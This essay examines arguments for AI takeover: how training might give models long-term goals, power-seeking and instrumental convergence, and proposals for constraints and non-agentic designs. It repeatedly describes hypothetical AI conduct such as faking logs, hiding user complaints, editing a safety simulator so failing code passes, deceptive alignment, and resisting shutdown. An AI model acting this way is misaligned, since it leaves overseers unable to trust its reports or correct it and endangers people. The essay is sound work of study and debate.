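*Two Tales of AI Takeover*, an essay that disputes the usual arguments for AI takeover, describes the gap between task goals and standing goals with two formulas. Let i be a training episode, which is one attempt at a task from start to score, and let O be an outcome. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* accepts that a capable system may fit the first formula:

∀i ∃O : the system pursues O in episode i

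For every episode, there is some outcome the system pursues. The takeover arguments need the second formula:

∃O ∀i : the system pursues O in episode i

A system can pursue some outcome in every episode without pursuing the same outcome each time. A satnav, for example, has a destination on every trip, but no single address is the destination of every trip. According to the essay, Barnett and Gillen establish at most that a system pursues some outcome in each episode. They come closest to establishing that it pursues the same outcome in all of them when they suggest that training on ambitious tasks may leave a system with ambitious motives. But they also write that such a system at first has little reason to have completely stable goals, and according to the essay, they never explain how stable ones would develop.

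The essay calls the disputed idea "consequentialist planning". A system does this if it prefers the same outcomes whatever its task, those outcomes lie beyond the end of the episode, and it chooses its actions mainly to bring them about. That is roughly what "long-term consequentialist" means here. The essay gives the example of an assistant asked to get you to a meeting next Thursday. The assistant sets reminders and picks a sensible hour, so it is pursuing an outcome several days away. In another episode it investigates a scientific question, and the two outcomes have nothing in common except that somebody asked for them.

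According to the essay, Yudkowsky would probably answer that something must be selecting all these plans. If a system reliably produces helpful plans on every task, it must be using some criterion that stays the same from task to task and takes later consequences into account. The essay accepts this, but argues that a system can follow a constant rule for taking on goals without pursuing a constant outcome. It also points out that one can describe any behaviour, after the fact, as maximising something.

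The reply is logically correct, but following a rule and pursuing an outcome can lead to very similar behaviour. On most tasks, a system that follows the rule "do what the user asks" would act the same way as one that pursues high user ratings, and a score based on ratings would reward them equally. But the second system could also get high ratings by deceiving users. Which system we get depends on what training does in practice, and researchers have suggested several ways it could produce the second.

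### Habits that help with most jobs

The simplest route to long-term goals starts with rewarding a system for completing many different jobs, such as writing an app, proving a theorem or designing a drug. A few things help with most of these jobs, such as extra computing power or wider permissions. Training strengthens behaviour that tends to come before a reward, so it strengthens the habit of seeking them. Eventually the system may seek them on every job, including new jobs where they don't help.

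A system might learn to want more computing power even when it doesn't help, because training may only weakly favor being selective. Suppose a system succeeds at 50% of its jobs. Getting more computing power raises its success rate to 60% on eight jobs in ten, but wastes time on the other two and lowers the rate there to 45%. A system that always gets more succeeds 57% of the time overall, and one that gets more only when it helps succeeds 58% of the time. Training therefore strongly favors getting more computing power, which adds seven percentage points, but only weakly favors being selective, which adds one more. If computing power helped on only two jobs in ten, always getting it would lower the success rate to 48%, which is worse than never getting it.

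This route therefore works only if the training jobs offer chances to gain such resources and taking them usually helps. It also doesn't make the system's goals any longer-term, since a system can grab computing power on every job without caring what happens to it after the job ends.

Christiano thought that a system that earns high reward in many different situations is particularly likely to want reward itself, or something that consistently accompanies it. He expected this tendency to grow as models became more competent, but he didn't think it had much to do with long tasks. If he is right, an AI trained on thousands of varied ten-minute jobs could be more likely to develop a standing goal than one trained on a few very long jobs.

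*Two Tales of AI Takeover* objects that reward has no obvious meaning once training is over. During training, reward is a number that tells the training program how to adjust the system, but afterwards there may be no such number. To take over the world for the sake of reward, the system would have to permanently want something that still exists, such as a figure stored in a particular datacenter. Wanting only a high score in the current episode would have worked just as well in training. The essay notes that people who lose their faith don't usually devote themselves to whatever God would have wanted if he had existed. It suggests that a system might similarly become a limited sort of flatterer, which says what its raters like to hear and otherwise falls back on its old habits.

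Soares's example of human desires is some evidence for the opposing view. Wanting good food helped people's ancestors have descendants, and people still want it even though many have decided not to have children. A proxy for success can apparently become a lasting goal and persist when conditions change. But evolution shaped people over whole lifetimes, in which food today affected survival next year, and short training episodes have no such link between the present and the distant future.

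### Problems that people discover late

Christiano described a way around this in a 2022 discussion with the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, who had argued that AI with only short-term goals could do much valuable work. Suppose a company trains an AI to write software and scores each program by what happens in its first hour of use. This rewards good code, but also code that fakes the logs or hides users' complaints. Weeks later the company notices the tampering, labels those programs as bad examples, and trains the AI on those labels.

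The AI may learn either not to tamper at all or only to avoid tampering that people will discover later. The second lesson requires it to care about what people find out weeks from now, so the company has lengthened the AI's goal horizon while trying to fix a short-term problem.

Christiano also described this as a kind of selection. Suppose 95% of the candidate systems have short-term goals and tamper whenever it helps their score, while 5% have long-term goals and are more careful. If each round of late checks removes nine in ten of the short-term systems but only one in ten of the long-term ones, then after two rounds 81% of the remaining systems have long-term goals.

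However, an honest system would pass every check. If the original mix was 90% short-term tamperers, 5% careful long-term systems and 5% honest ones, the systems remaining after two rounds would be about 50% honest and 41% long-term. So late checks alone don't favour long-term goals over honesty, and the outcome depends on how often training produces each kind of system. Real training also usually adjusts one network rather than selecting from many, although the same considerations apply to which adjustments it makes.

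Edelman thought companies would be unlikely to let this happen, because tampering would hurt them. He saw using an AI that fakes its results as more like employing a dishonest accountant than like polluting the air, which harms other people. Christiano agreed that people would probably adopt an easy technical fix if there was one. Without one, he expected competition to push companies toward training away whatever problems they could see. He guessed there was a 40% chance of serious trouble with tampering if developers kept using roughly the methods they used then.

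### Many long-term goals and the same good score

Christiano's other route doesn't require anyone to reward long-term behaviour at all. It goes like this:

1. At some point in training, the system happens to have a long-term goal, which could be almost anything.
2. It understands that training will change it if it scores badly.
3. Its goal will probably do better if later versions of the system still have it.
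4. It therefore tries to score well.
5. The training process sees a good score and has no reason to remove the goal.

A huge range of long-term goals could lead to good performance in this way, but only a few short-term goals would, such as wanting a good score on the current task. So training for short-term performance could still produce a system with long-term goals, even if its long-term reasoning was worse than a person's. Christiano called the idea speculative but plausible. He gave it about a 25% chance of becoming a serious problem soon enough to matter and resisting simple fixes.

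The argument is weak at its first step, because it explains why training might fail to remove a long-term goal but not why the goal would appear. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* illustrates this with a parody by the researcher Quintin Pope. An image-generating network could draw a llama in its early layers, delete it, and then draw what the user wanted. There are very many possible llamas and only one way to draw the picture without one, so by counting alone we should expect secret llamas. We don't expect them, because nothing in training would lead the network to draw them.

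The number of suitable long-term goals can matter, but only in combination with how likely training is to produce each one. If there are a million such goals and training has a one in a billion chance of producing each, the chance of it producing any of them is only one in a thousand. A single short-term goal with a one in ten chance would be a hundred times as likely.

Some researchers think long-term goals are likely because they are simple. Evan Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (evhub, 2022) makes one of the best-known cases for this kind of outcome. As *Two Tales of AI Takeover* explains his reasoning, a network first learns rough stand-ins for success, and turning these into long-term goals is then a short and simple change. A time limit would be an extra condition that the network has to store. But many goals already have an end point. The goal of baking a loaf of bread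 needs no added time limit, and the goal of winning a particular chess match leaves nothing to do once the match is won.

The long-term system also needs extra machinery. Like a system whose goal is the task itself, it has to work out what training rewards, but it also has to keep a separate goal and connect the two. Edelman added that a system with a suitable short-term goal can learn what scores well gradually, over many episodes, while one with an unrelated long-term goal has to work out each time how a good score would serve that goal. He therefore expected the first kind to score better.

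The order in which a network learns things may matter most. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, argues that a model is very unlikely to acquire long-term goals while it is only learning to predict text. By the time reinforcement learning starts, it should already understand what its developers want. If it understands this well before it develops goals that last from one episode to the next, training can motivate it directly to do the intended task. This is a good reason to doubt that models usually develop long-term goals first. But the argument is weaker if people later train the same model for long periods on ambitious projects, since a new long-term goal could then appear in a system that already knows about training, though the system might not be able to hide it.

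A long-term goal can also become permanent when a user supplies it in a prompt and the system then protects it, because the system can hardly achieve the goal after losing it. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* points out that having a reason to do something is different from having sufficient reason. A person who wants money has some reason to rob a badly guarded bank, but most people have other values that outweigh that reason. Similarly, an AI that adopts a goal because it wants to be helpful may care more about being helpful than about keeping that goal. The goal could still become permanent if the system lacks such values or if they are weaker than the goal.

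### Does greater ability make a system more rational?

Greater ability may push every system toward being an agent, whichever route training takes. David Krueger, an AI researcher, called this the convergent rationality thesis in 2019. Rohin Shah, who then wrote an AI alignment newsletter, summarised it as the claim that AI systems must become more rational, or more like agents, as they become more capable. Krueger thought "must" was too strong and preferred to say that unlimited growth in ability drives unlimited growth in rationality.

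The best argument Shah found for the thesis was that, for a complicated enough task, the simplest solution training can find is a system that itself searches for solutions. Shah expected agents anyway, because people use AI to achieve their goals. People and their AI must therefore pursue those goals together, and nobody knew how to build a superintelligent AI that left people to pursue the goals on their own. Krueger instead had in mind that a system that didn't think of itself as an agent might start to do so, even if its developers had tried to avoid building an agent. He suspected that disagreement about this was behind many of the disputes between machine learning researchers and people who worry about AI takeover, but he admitted that his thesis wasn't yet precise enough to accept or reject.

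Even if the thesis is true, we can infer little from it about how far ahead a system's goals reach. Krueger asked Shah about agents that care only about the next million years, or only about the next hundred-millionth of a second. Shah thought both could be rational and competent, although the one with the shorter horizon would have strange preferences.

They did agree that a horizon that keeps moving is odd. An engineering AI that always cares about only the next seven days might use up next week's steel on Monday to finish a part by Sunday. The following Monday it needs the steel, and its earlier choice now looks like a mistake. A more rational system might try to remove this inconsistency. But on the first Monday the AI cares only about the first week, so it would prefer its later self to keep caring about that same week. That would make it consistent without giving it any interest in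 next year. Anyone arguing that rationality leads to long-term goals therefore still needs to explain where the long horizon comes from.

### Whether today's models settle the matter

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks the picture of an AI pursuing a single, clear goal poorly describes the models that companies actually train. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he describes the usual case for power-seeking much as above, with habits learned on many tasks carrying over to the real world. He complains that its supporters treat "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" as proof. In his experience, people who don't work on AI systems every day underestimate how often neat stories about these systems turn out to be wrong.

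His more specific objection is about where models get their motives. While learning to predict human writing, a model picks up a huge range of humanlike characters, or personas. He says later training seems to select among these personas more than it gives the model a new goal. Later training can also teach the model how to do a task, so it doesn't have to work out every method from the desired result. A model that learned to write software the way a conscientious programmer does might never consider seizing a datacenter to improve its chances of finishing.

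This makes a single standing goal less likely, but it doesn't make models safe, and Amodei doesn't claim it does. He expects some of the strange behaviours that training produces to be persistent and focused, and he notes that models become more coherent over long periods as they learn to complete longer tasks. A model might take an idea about animal rights to a murderous extreme, or decide that it is in a video game whose aim is to eliminate the other players. It might even seek power because it has adopted the character of a power-hungry villain from a story, and the argument from incentives isn't needed to explain that.

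A critic replied online that none of this addresses the real argument. The critic said that choosing actions for their outcomes is useful because of how the world works, as markets, biology and war show, and that this was true before language models existed. On this view, present models do it only weakly because they aren't yet very powerful. The critic also claimed that an AI with no tendency to seek power won't be powerful enough for the work people most want from it, and that if somebody built a powerful AI without that tendency, somebody else could fairly easily build a stronger one that had it. Another reader recalled a similar point of Yudkowsky's, that killing the programmers would lead to more paperclips whatever kind of mind was looking for ways to make them.

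That fact shows which plans would work, but a trained AI won't necessarily make all of them. A defender of Amodei's position gave the example of an AI trained to write code. It might fully understand that ruling the world would improve its chances of finishing a program, and still just write the program, because its training had shaped it to write code rather than to maximise the probability that code gets written. Human experts often work this way, recognising a good move from long practice without comparing distant outcomes. The defender admitted that people couldn't have reached the Moon by habit alone. The defender also wouldn't have wanted to risk building a very powerful AI on the strength of this argument.

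The critic wasn't persuaded by the experts, and thought that settings with ruthless competition and no limits on time or resources were more instructive. In those settings, systems that plan far ahead and gather resources may well push out the rest. But a company that wants a rocket by a certain date and within a certain budget is setting a task with limited time and resources. The claim that somebody else will build a stronger and less restrained system may also be correct, but that depends on what rival companies choose to build and what governments let them run.

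## How time horizon and constraints change the danger of a goal

An AI's goal can cause trouble without being sinister. The usual worry is instrumental convergence, the claim that many different goals give reason to seek the same means. These means usually include staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, and acquiring resources and information. For example, a robot whose goal is to fetch coffee has reason to avoid being shut down, because it couldn't then fetch the coffee. A system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible has reason to stop people from making it aim for fewer, because fewer would then get made. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) traces the idea mainly to Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012.

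Most of these means cost something now and pay off later. How strongly a goal favours them therefore depends on the goal horizon.

### When gathering resources pays

Suppose a system can start making one unit of something a day now, or spend ten days acquiring machines and then make 1.5 units a day. Over the next T days, starting now produces T units, and acquiring the machines first produces 1.5 × (T − 10), which is larger only when T is more than 30. A system that cares only about the next three weeks therefore has no reason to acquire the machines, however single-minded it is.

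If there is also a 50% chance that people stop the system while it is gathering, leaving it with no output, its expected output falls to 0.75 × (T − 10). This is less than T for every T, so gathering lowers expected output even if the system's goal covers the next million years. If the chance of being stopped stays the same but the machines triple the system's output, expected output is 1.5 × (T − 10), and gathering again raises it when T is more than 30 days.

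| Days the system cares about | Start at once | Gather, 1.5-fold gain, no risk | Gather, 1.5-fold gain, 50% risk | Gather, threefold gain, 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 15 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 15 | 30 |
| 100 | 100 | 135 | 67.5 | 135 |
| 365 | 365 | 532.5 | 266.25 | 532.5 |

Whether gathering is worthwhile depends on the horizon and on the gain multiplied by the chance of getting away with it. If that product is one or less, gathering isn't worthwhile at any horizon. If the gain is a thousandfold and the chance of success is 1%, the product is ten, and gathering is worthwhile for horizons longer than about 11 days.

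A long horizon can also make the gain itself larger, because resources help to get more resources. Suppose the system can repeat the ten-day round, multiplying its daily output by 1.5 each time. It should keep gathering as long as more than 30 days remain. With a horizon of 100 days, it gathers for 70 and works for 30, and ends with about 513 units, compared with 100 if it starts work at once. A single 50% chance of being stopped lowers the expected total to about 256, which is still much better than 100. That single risk deters the system only if its horizon is shorter than about 66 days. A fresh 50% risk in every round would deter it at any horizon, because each round would then multiply its expected daily output by 0.75. So a single inspection might be enough to deter a system with a short horizon, but a system with a long horizon needs repeated inspections.

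All this assumes that more is always better. A system that wants exactly 20 units can make them in 20 days and has little use for extra machines, although it might want a spare in case one breaks.

### From useful power to seeking power

Tarsney asks how much we can predict about an agent if we know nothing about its goals. The agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events, and each branch ends in an outcome. It always makes the choices with the highest expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Tarsney draws the values the agent places on outcomes at random. Every way of assigning the same set of values to the outcomes is equally likely, and no pattern of values is ruled out except indifference to everything.

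In this setting, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. Tarsney defines four versions of "wider". If one path leaves open everything that another does, plus something else, a random agent is more likely than not to take it. If the path widens the options in every direction, as more money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to take it and will accept some risk to do so. The other two versions ignore which outcomes the agent can influence. Under one, a random agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position than the less powerful one, and under the other it is at least as likely to.

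Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One path lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 25% and leaves the rest at about 8% each. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the other nine prefers the first path, which makes it certain to be happy. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 25% chance instead of 11%. Ranking the two paths by power therefore can't predict both agents' choices. Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict which ones random agents will tend to prefer.

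Instrumental convergence is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning it could bring about almost any outcome almost at will. Most agents would then want that power, unless they already expect something nearly as good or the attempt has serious downsides. In a world with many strong rivals, instrumental convergence may have little predictive value.

Tarsney's agents care only about the outcomes at the ends of the branches, so spending ten days gathering machines doesn't matter to them unless the delay changes the outcome. The model therefore leaves out the lost time that made gathering machines a bad idea for the system with a three-week horizon.

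Even if power would help an agent, the agent may not seek it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often conflate. The first is that some means would help with a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those means. The third is that they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. Thorstad, too, uses the example of a bank robbery, which would bring him useful money but is ruled out by his other values. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, and he thinks the argument's supporters have mostly shown the first.

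His main target is a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. It concerns an agent that collects a reward in each state of the world it visits, with later rewards counting for less. In one example, the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right with more options, or be shut down for good. For any set of rewards, at least as many ways of assigning them to the states favour going right as going left, and at least as many favour going left as being shut down. In this sense, most goals favour staying on.

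The theorem holds however steeply the agent discounts the future. This is consistent with the 30-day example, because here the larger room is one step away and the agent doesn't have to wait for its extra options. In the factory example, with no fixed end date, gathering resources for a 1.5-fold gain is worthwhile only if the system values each day's output at more than about 96% of the previous day's. Turner and colleagues did conjecture that agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but only for agents that hardly discount the future.

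Thorstad objects that counting arrangements of rewards can give silly results. Suppose developers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of states where the agent can only count sheep and can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than either room, so by the same count most goals favour going there. If we reply that a sensible agent would see all this sheep-counting as much the same, we are no longer relying on the count. The count also doesn't measure how easily training could have produced each goal, which was the same problem with counting secret llamas.

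This is a good objection to any argument that treats an AI's goals as random, but it doesn't show that training gives AI systems reliable scruples. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o answered that it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that the model could identify what people would object to, but much weaker evidence about what a far more capable system would do on a real project.

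### How much a safe objective has to specify

A different kind of proof shows when pursuing an imperfect goal ends badly. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine a coding agent that runs software for an electricity grid. The company rewards it for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered by sensors, so the agent makes the sensors less strict, then edits the simulator so its code still passes. Its score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

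The proof compares two kinds of ignorance. An untrained robot that moves arbitrarily will probably fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary objective might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between these two cases. They then prove that an objective can keep a very capable agent above the threshold only if it contains enough information about what its designers want:

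I ≥ (1/p) × D(v ‖ u)

Here I is the information in bits, and v is the threshold. The number u is the average value of the result when the agent pursues an arbitrary objective, plus half a standard deviation. The number p is a ceiling on how likely a capable agent is to be able to produce any particular outcome it aims for, averaged over the ways the world might turn out to be. D measures how different v and u are:

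D(v ‖ u) = v log₂(v/u) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u))

The factor 1/p appears because the designers' favourite safe outcome may prove impossible. The objective must then identify roughly 1/p safe alternatives before one is likely to be achievable.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes and that the agent would need millions or billions of such descriptions, more than anyone could supply. But the formula gives much smaller numbers unless its inputs are extreme. With v = 0.5 and u = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Even with u = 10⁻⁸⁰ and p = one in a billion, the minimum is about 16 gigabytes. All of this must be information about what people want, which most data isn't, and the true value of p could be far smaller. Still, the theorem alone doesn't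 show that the requirement can't be met.

It also assumes that the agent learns nothing about other outcomes by learning the value of one. But people who dislike one blackout generally dislike the next. A second theorem allows for this by grouping outcomes of equal value, and p becomes the chance that the agent can reach at least one outcome in a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this helps little if the outcomes in a group are either all reachable or all unreachable. But if a group contains a thousand outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being reachable, the chance for the group is about one in a thousand, and the minimum falls by a factor of a thousand.

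Two more assumptions matter for real systems: designers fix the objective once, before the agent learns about its surroundings, and the agent then maximises it with full knowledge of how the world works. Marklund and colleagues say their results don't explicitly cover systems that developers train and then deploy without further learning. They suggest letting an agent keep learning what people want. They also prove that, under a mild condition, some objective with very little information can do better than ignorance if designers limit how hard the agent optimises it.

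The theorem doesn't specify a time horizon for the goal. An "outcome" is the whole series of things the agent will observe, and that series could end within hours. The danger comes from great ability combined with a poor objective, so a short horizon reduces it only by limiting what the agent can do in that time.

### Preferences about the way there

An AI could also care about things besides the future state of the world, such as the present or how things are done. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes proposed building AI that combines such preferences with preferences about future states. He hoped such an AI could be both capable and corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it.

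In his sketch, an AI might want there to be lots of paperclips and also want humans to remain in control. It learns both ideas from labelled examples and judges each plan by how well it fits them. The word "remain" matters because an AI that only wanted humans to end up in control might lock them somewhere safe, gather as much power as possible and hand it over later. That plan fits "humans will eventually be in control" but not "humans will remain in control".

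Byrnes argued that if an agent acts optimally on preferences about the world in ten years, you can guess that it will seek power even if you don't know what it wants. An agent that cares only about the next five seconds, and gets new preferences every five seconds, would behave very differently. But Byrnes doubted that very short-sighted systems could invent powerful new technology. So he wanted an AI that plans ahead and sets itself new subgoals, but doesn't judge its plans by the distant future alone.

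One critic replied that the part of the AI that makes its plans succeed would also learn to fool the part that recognises human control. Byrnes answered with the example of Sally, who wants to save the rainforest. She judges a plan by her own understanding of it, so she would refuse a machine that merely made her believe the forest was safe. He thought an AI could care about human control in the same way. But he admitted that Sally and her colleague Ahmed, who shares her goal, might disagree about strange cases that neither had considered. An AI inventing new technology would presumably meet many such cases, so this is a serious gap in his answer.

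Another critic asked whether an AI's preferences would carry over to a successor it builds. An AI that wants more people to live will build a successor that wants the same, but one that merely refuses to commit murder itself may not pass the refusal on, just as someone who finds insects disgusting may be happy for somebody else to pick them up. Byrnes thought that wanting people to remain in control avoids this problem, since a successor that took control would violate that preference too. That seems right, provided the AI's idea of control stays the same when it builds the successor. The critics also complained that nobody had specified how the AI should weigh its preferences against each other, and it is easy to imagine a trade-off working when its details are left vague.

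The proposal shows that a capable planner can care about more than the distant future, but not that developers can produce the mixture they want. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes still expected that without a conceptual breakthrough, future AI would pursue its goals with callous indifference to whether people live or die.

### Refusing to go rogue

Carlsmith is more hopeful, partly because he requires less of AI systems. The instruction-following systems he favours need only intermediate ability, enough to help people make the next generation safe. People would have to trust such an AI only to turn down the opportunities to seek power that it actually gets, not to run the future. Developers can also reduce the number of these opportunities.

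According to Carlsmith, whether an AI takes an opportunity to gain power depends on how much it wants the power, how content it would be without it, how averse it is to the methods required, and how much it fears failing. Wanting power usually requires a long time horizon, because the effort takes time to produce benefits. Carlsmith accepts that companies will want some AIs to pursue results over years. But he sees no strong commercial reason to build one that cares about all future galaxies, and he thinks AIs with short-term motives could do a lot of useful work, including monitoring other systems and helping with alignment research.

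For AIs that do pursue long-term results, Carlsmith relies on motives about actions rather than their consequences. An agent that refuses to lie, for example, checks whether its current action is a lie. It isn't trying to minimise lying, so it tells the truth now even if that will predictably lead it to tell five lies later. He wants an AI to follow instructions in the same way, obeying an instruction now even if that leads to its shutdown and prevents it from obeying later ones. If someone tells it to make money over ten years, it works towards that goal because that is what following the instruction means.

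Some researchers think capable agents will drop such motives because their inconsistency over time puts the agents at a disadvantage. Carlsmith replies that it matters how large the disadvantage is. People who want to be more successful would usually gain more from a public speaking class than from making their preferences perfectly consistent. He takes a simpler problem more seriously. An AI that can't break the law will sometimes make less money, and the harder it pursues money, the more reason it has to get around that constraint.

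That pressure can make a rule fail in two ways. The AI may find a harmful plan that the rule doesn't quite cover, or decide that breaking the rule is worth it this time. Carlsmith doesn't think absolute prohibitions solve the second problem, since an AI might become obsessed with avoiding the slightest risk of breaking one. He would give each rule a large but limited weight.

The factory example shows how the horizon affects whether a rule with limited weight holds. In the case with a threefold gain and a 50% risk of being stopped, suppose that acquiring the machines breaks a rule, which the system counts as a loss of 100 units. Before subtracting this penalty, its expected gain over T days is 0.5 × T − 15 units. At 60 days the gain is 15 units, so the system follows the rule. At 230 days the gain equals the penalty, and at ten years it is about 1,800 units. Developers could raise the penalty,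 but no fixed penalty is large enough for a goal with no time limit and no upper bound. This supports Carlsmith's preference for limited goals and gives reason to doubt that the same rules would restrain an AI with unlimited ones.

He calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives to refuse power, and says that people who end up trying it should move quickly to something better. But he disputes that strange motives must lead to disaster. An image classifier can recognise cats in an inhuman way and still be right about nearly every photograph. An AI's version of honesty could likewise differ from ours in odd cases without failing in the cases that matter. The comparison is encouraging, but an AI that plans might search for exceptions to its version of honesty, and the photographs a classifier sees aren't usually chosen that way.

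### Shallow and deep constraints

Barnett and Gillen think the main problem with constraints is that the planner searches for ways around them. They call a constraint shallow if it is easy to specify but stops serving its purpose under that search. For example, an AI forbidden to make false statements can still mislead people by omitting facts or using words in technically correct ways. Similarly, a ban on recognisably murderous actions wouldn't slow down a determined murderer for long.

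Training may produce shallow constraints even when developers want something better. Barnett and Gillen imagine an AI trained to make money legally and ethically. During training, it tries to steal from bank accounts and is caught and penalised. It might then learn to want only honest money, or it might still want money of any kind but acquire a separate filter that blocks actions resembling theft. Both versions behave identically in training, but the one with the filter might later hire people to do the stealing. A chess program could fail similarly if its designers trained its rough evaluation of positions to favour keeping its bishops far apart. The program would override that preference when a deeper search showed that moving them together wins.

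Deep constraints keep their purpose in new situations, and Barnett and Gillen argue that they are usually most naturally expressed as outcomes. For honesty, you could check whether the conversation made the listener's beliefs less accurate, instead of whether each statement was true. The law likewise defines murder by its result, the killer's intention and what caused the death, rather than by a list of movements. On this view, constraints that hold up against a clever search for loopholes are often goals about the world, and are as hard to specify as any other goal.

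This is a strong point against long lists of forbidden actions, but a weaker one against Carlsmith, who hopes to train a general refusal to go rogue and to limit the number of ways an AI could do so. Barnett and Gillen themselves say robust constraints are possible, though a system looking for loopholes will keep testing them.

An outcome can also be near-term. Whether a conversation left someone misinformed, for example, is an outcome you can check when the conversation ends. A company could forbid its rocket designer to deceive the steel producer, and judge compliance by what the producer believes when signing the contract. If the designer wants one rocket by a certain date, breaking the rule can gain it at most that rocket, but it has far more to gain from finding a loophole if it wants as many rockets as possible for as long as possible.

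## Ways to do hard engineering without long-term goals

Limiting a planner's goals still leaves a planner in charge of building the rocket. Five proposals try to avoid using a planner, or at least an AI that cares about anything beyond its current task. Each has to address the fourth premise of the argument from hard engineering, that whatever builds the rocket must find responses to new obstacles by checking them against the outcome. The proposals differ mainly in who or what does this checking.

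### Short tasks under human direction

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed one answer in 2019, called "comprehensive AI services". He expected advanced AI to arrive as many separate services, each of which does a bounded job with limited time and computing power and then stops. For the rocket, one service might propose magnets, another might simulate the plasma, and a third might check their work for faults. The company compares the results and decides what to ask for next, so none of the services needs to share the company's goal of building a rocket.

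Barak and Edelman gave a reason to think that such a company could compete. People can judge some work, such as a bridge design, on its merits, but they can't judge a strategy for a company's next decade until somebody has tried it. Barak and Edelman expect AI to have a large advantage over people at the first kind of work and a small one at strategy, because the distant future is so hard to predict. A detailed weather model predicts tomorrow's weather much better than a simple rule of thumb does, but it is hardly better for a particular day next spring. If business is similarly hard to predict far ahead, a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers should be able to compete with one that AI runs entirely. They also cite Swedish army test scores, on which chief executives and politicians did less well than people in professions such as medicine and engineering.

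The test scores are weak evidence. If companies also choose chief executives for charm and stamina, they will end up with less clever ones on average than if they chose for cleverness alone, even if cleverness helps with the job. The point about prediction is stronger, but people running a rocket project can handle most surprises by reacting to them. An AI manager that can't foresee which supplier will fail in year six can still find a new one faster than a person could. Spare money and computing power are useful in almost any future, so an AI could benefit from gathering them without much forecasting.

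The more serious problem for Drexler's services is that the parts of a rocket affect each other, which enormously increases the number of cases to prepare for. Engineers can make the parts more independent by leaving some slack, but this can add a lot of weight. Suppose the engine, the radiation shield and the fuel tanks each weigh 100 tonnes, and each design team adds 10% so that it doesn't have to ask the others about every change. The ship now carries 30 extra tonnes, which might have been its entire payload.

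Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI means artificial superintelligence), gives an example where slack wouldn't help. Capable adults from a century before the invention of linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, try to invent it. Each works for an hour, leaves notes for the next person and gets fired. Byrnes thinks they would never succeed, however many there were and however good their notes. It takes more than an hour to get used to a large set of connected ideas, so nobody would ever be ready to add to them.

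If each person had five years instead of an hour, the arrangement would resemble a university department. The pieces of work therefore have a minimum size, which depends on how long a worker needs to absorb what others have already found out. A language model can read a shelf of notes in minutes, although Byrnes doubts that it could do much with a new science it had only read about and never trained on. Even if the services needed a month for each piece, each would still have a limited job.

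People could do the overall design themselves, but that would limit the speed. If they do a tenth of the work at their old pace, the project can go at most ten times faster, even if the AI services take no time. Barnett and Gillen's thirtyfold speed-up leaves people about 3% of the work, and companies will be tempted to hand that over too. So splitting the work into short tasks looks like a good way to build the fiftieth fusion rocket, when engineers know where to divide it. Engineers could probably build the first one this way too, but more slowly, and with people doing the long-term part.

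### Systems that only write plans

A company in a hurry might prefer to ask for the whole plan. Ngo's hypothetical planner would write one but not carry it out. The company would describe its workshops, budget and suppliers, and ask for a plan to build a fusion rocket. If the steel turned out to be bad, the company would describe the new situation and ask again.

In the dialogue between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky asked where the safety was supposed to come from. If a superintelligence designed tiny machines and wrote them down as DNA sequences, he argued, it would make no obvious difference whether it sent the sequences straight to a laboratory or people read them first and retyped them into an email. He compared asking for a planning system that wasn't consequentialist to asking for water that wasn't wet, because a plan that works is a route to an outcome, whatever produced it. He also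 warned that a plan able to kill or manipulate its readers in an imaginary situation might do the same to its real readers.

Ngo suggested simplifying the plans until only their broad outlines remained. This would leave less room for anything hidden, but the difficulty of a fusion engine is mostly in the details.

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* develops Yudkowsky's point in a paraphrased conversation with John Wentworth, an alignment researcher. Wentworth imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, with the ones most likely to work at the top. Most of those plans involve acquiring resources, and most ways of acquiring resources are bad for people, because human values are complicated and a plan can cure cancer while ignoring nearly all of them. Even though nobody has chosen or acted on a plan, an honest machine that reads out plans from the top of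 the list will probably read out a harmful one. Wentworth thinks many people expect about half of a hundred plans from such a machine to be reasonable, which he considers far too optimistic.

How much this matters depends on how accurate the reviewers are and what share of the plans they see are good. Suppose they always recognise a good plan but wrongly approve one harmful plan in a thousand. If half of the plans are good, they will approve a thousand good plans for every harmful one. If only one plan in a million is good, the same reviewers will approve about a thousand harmful plans for every good one.

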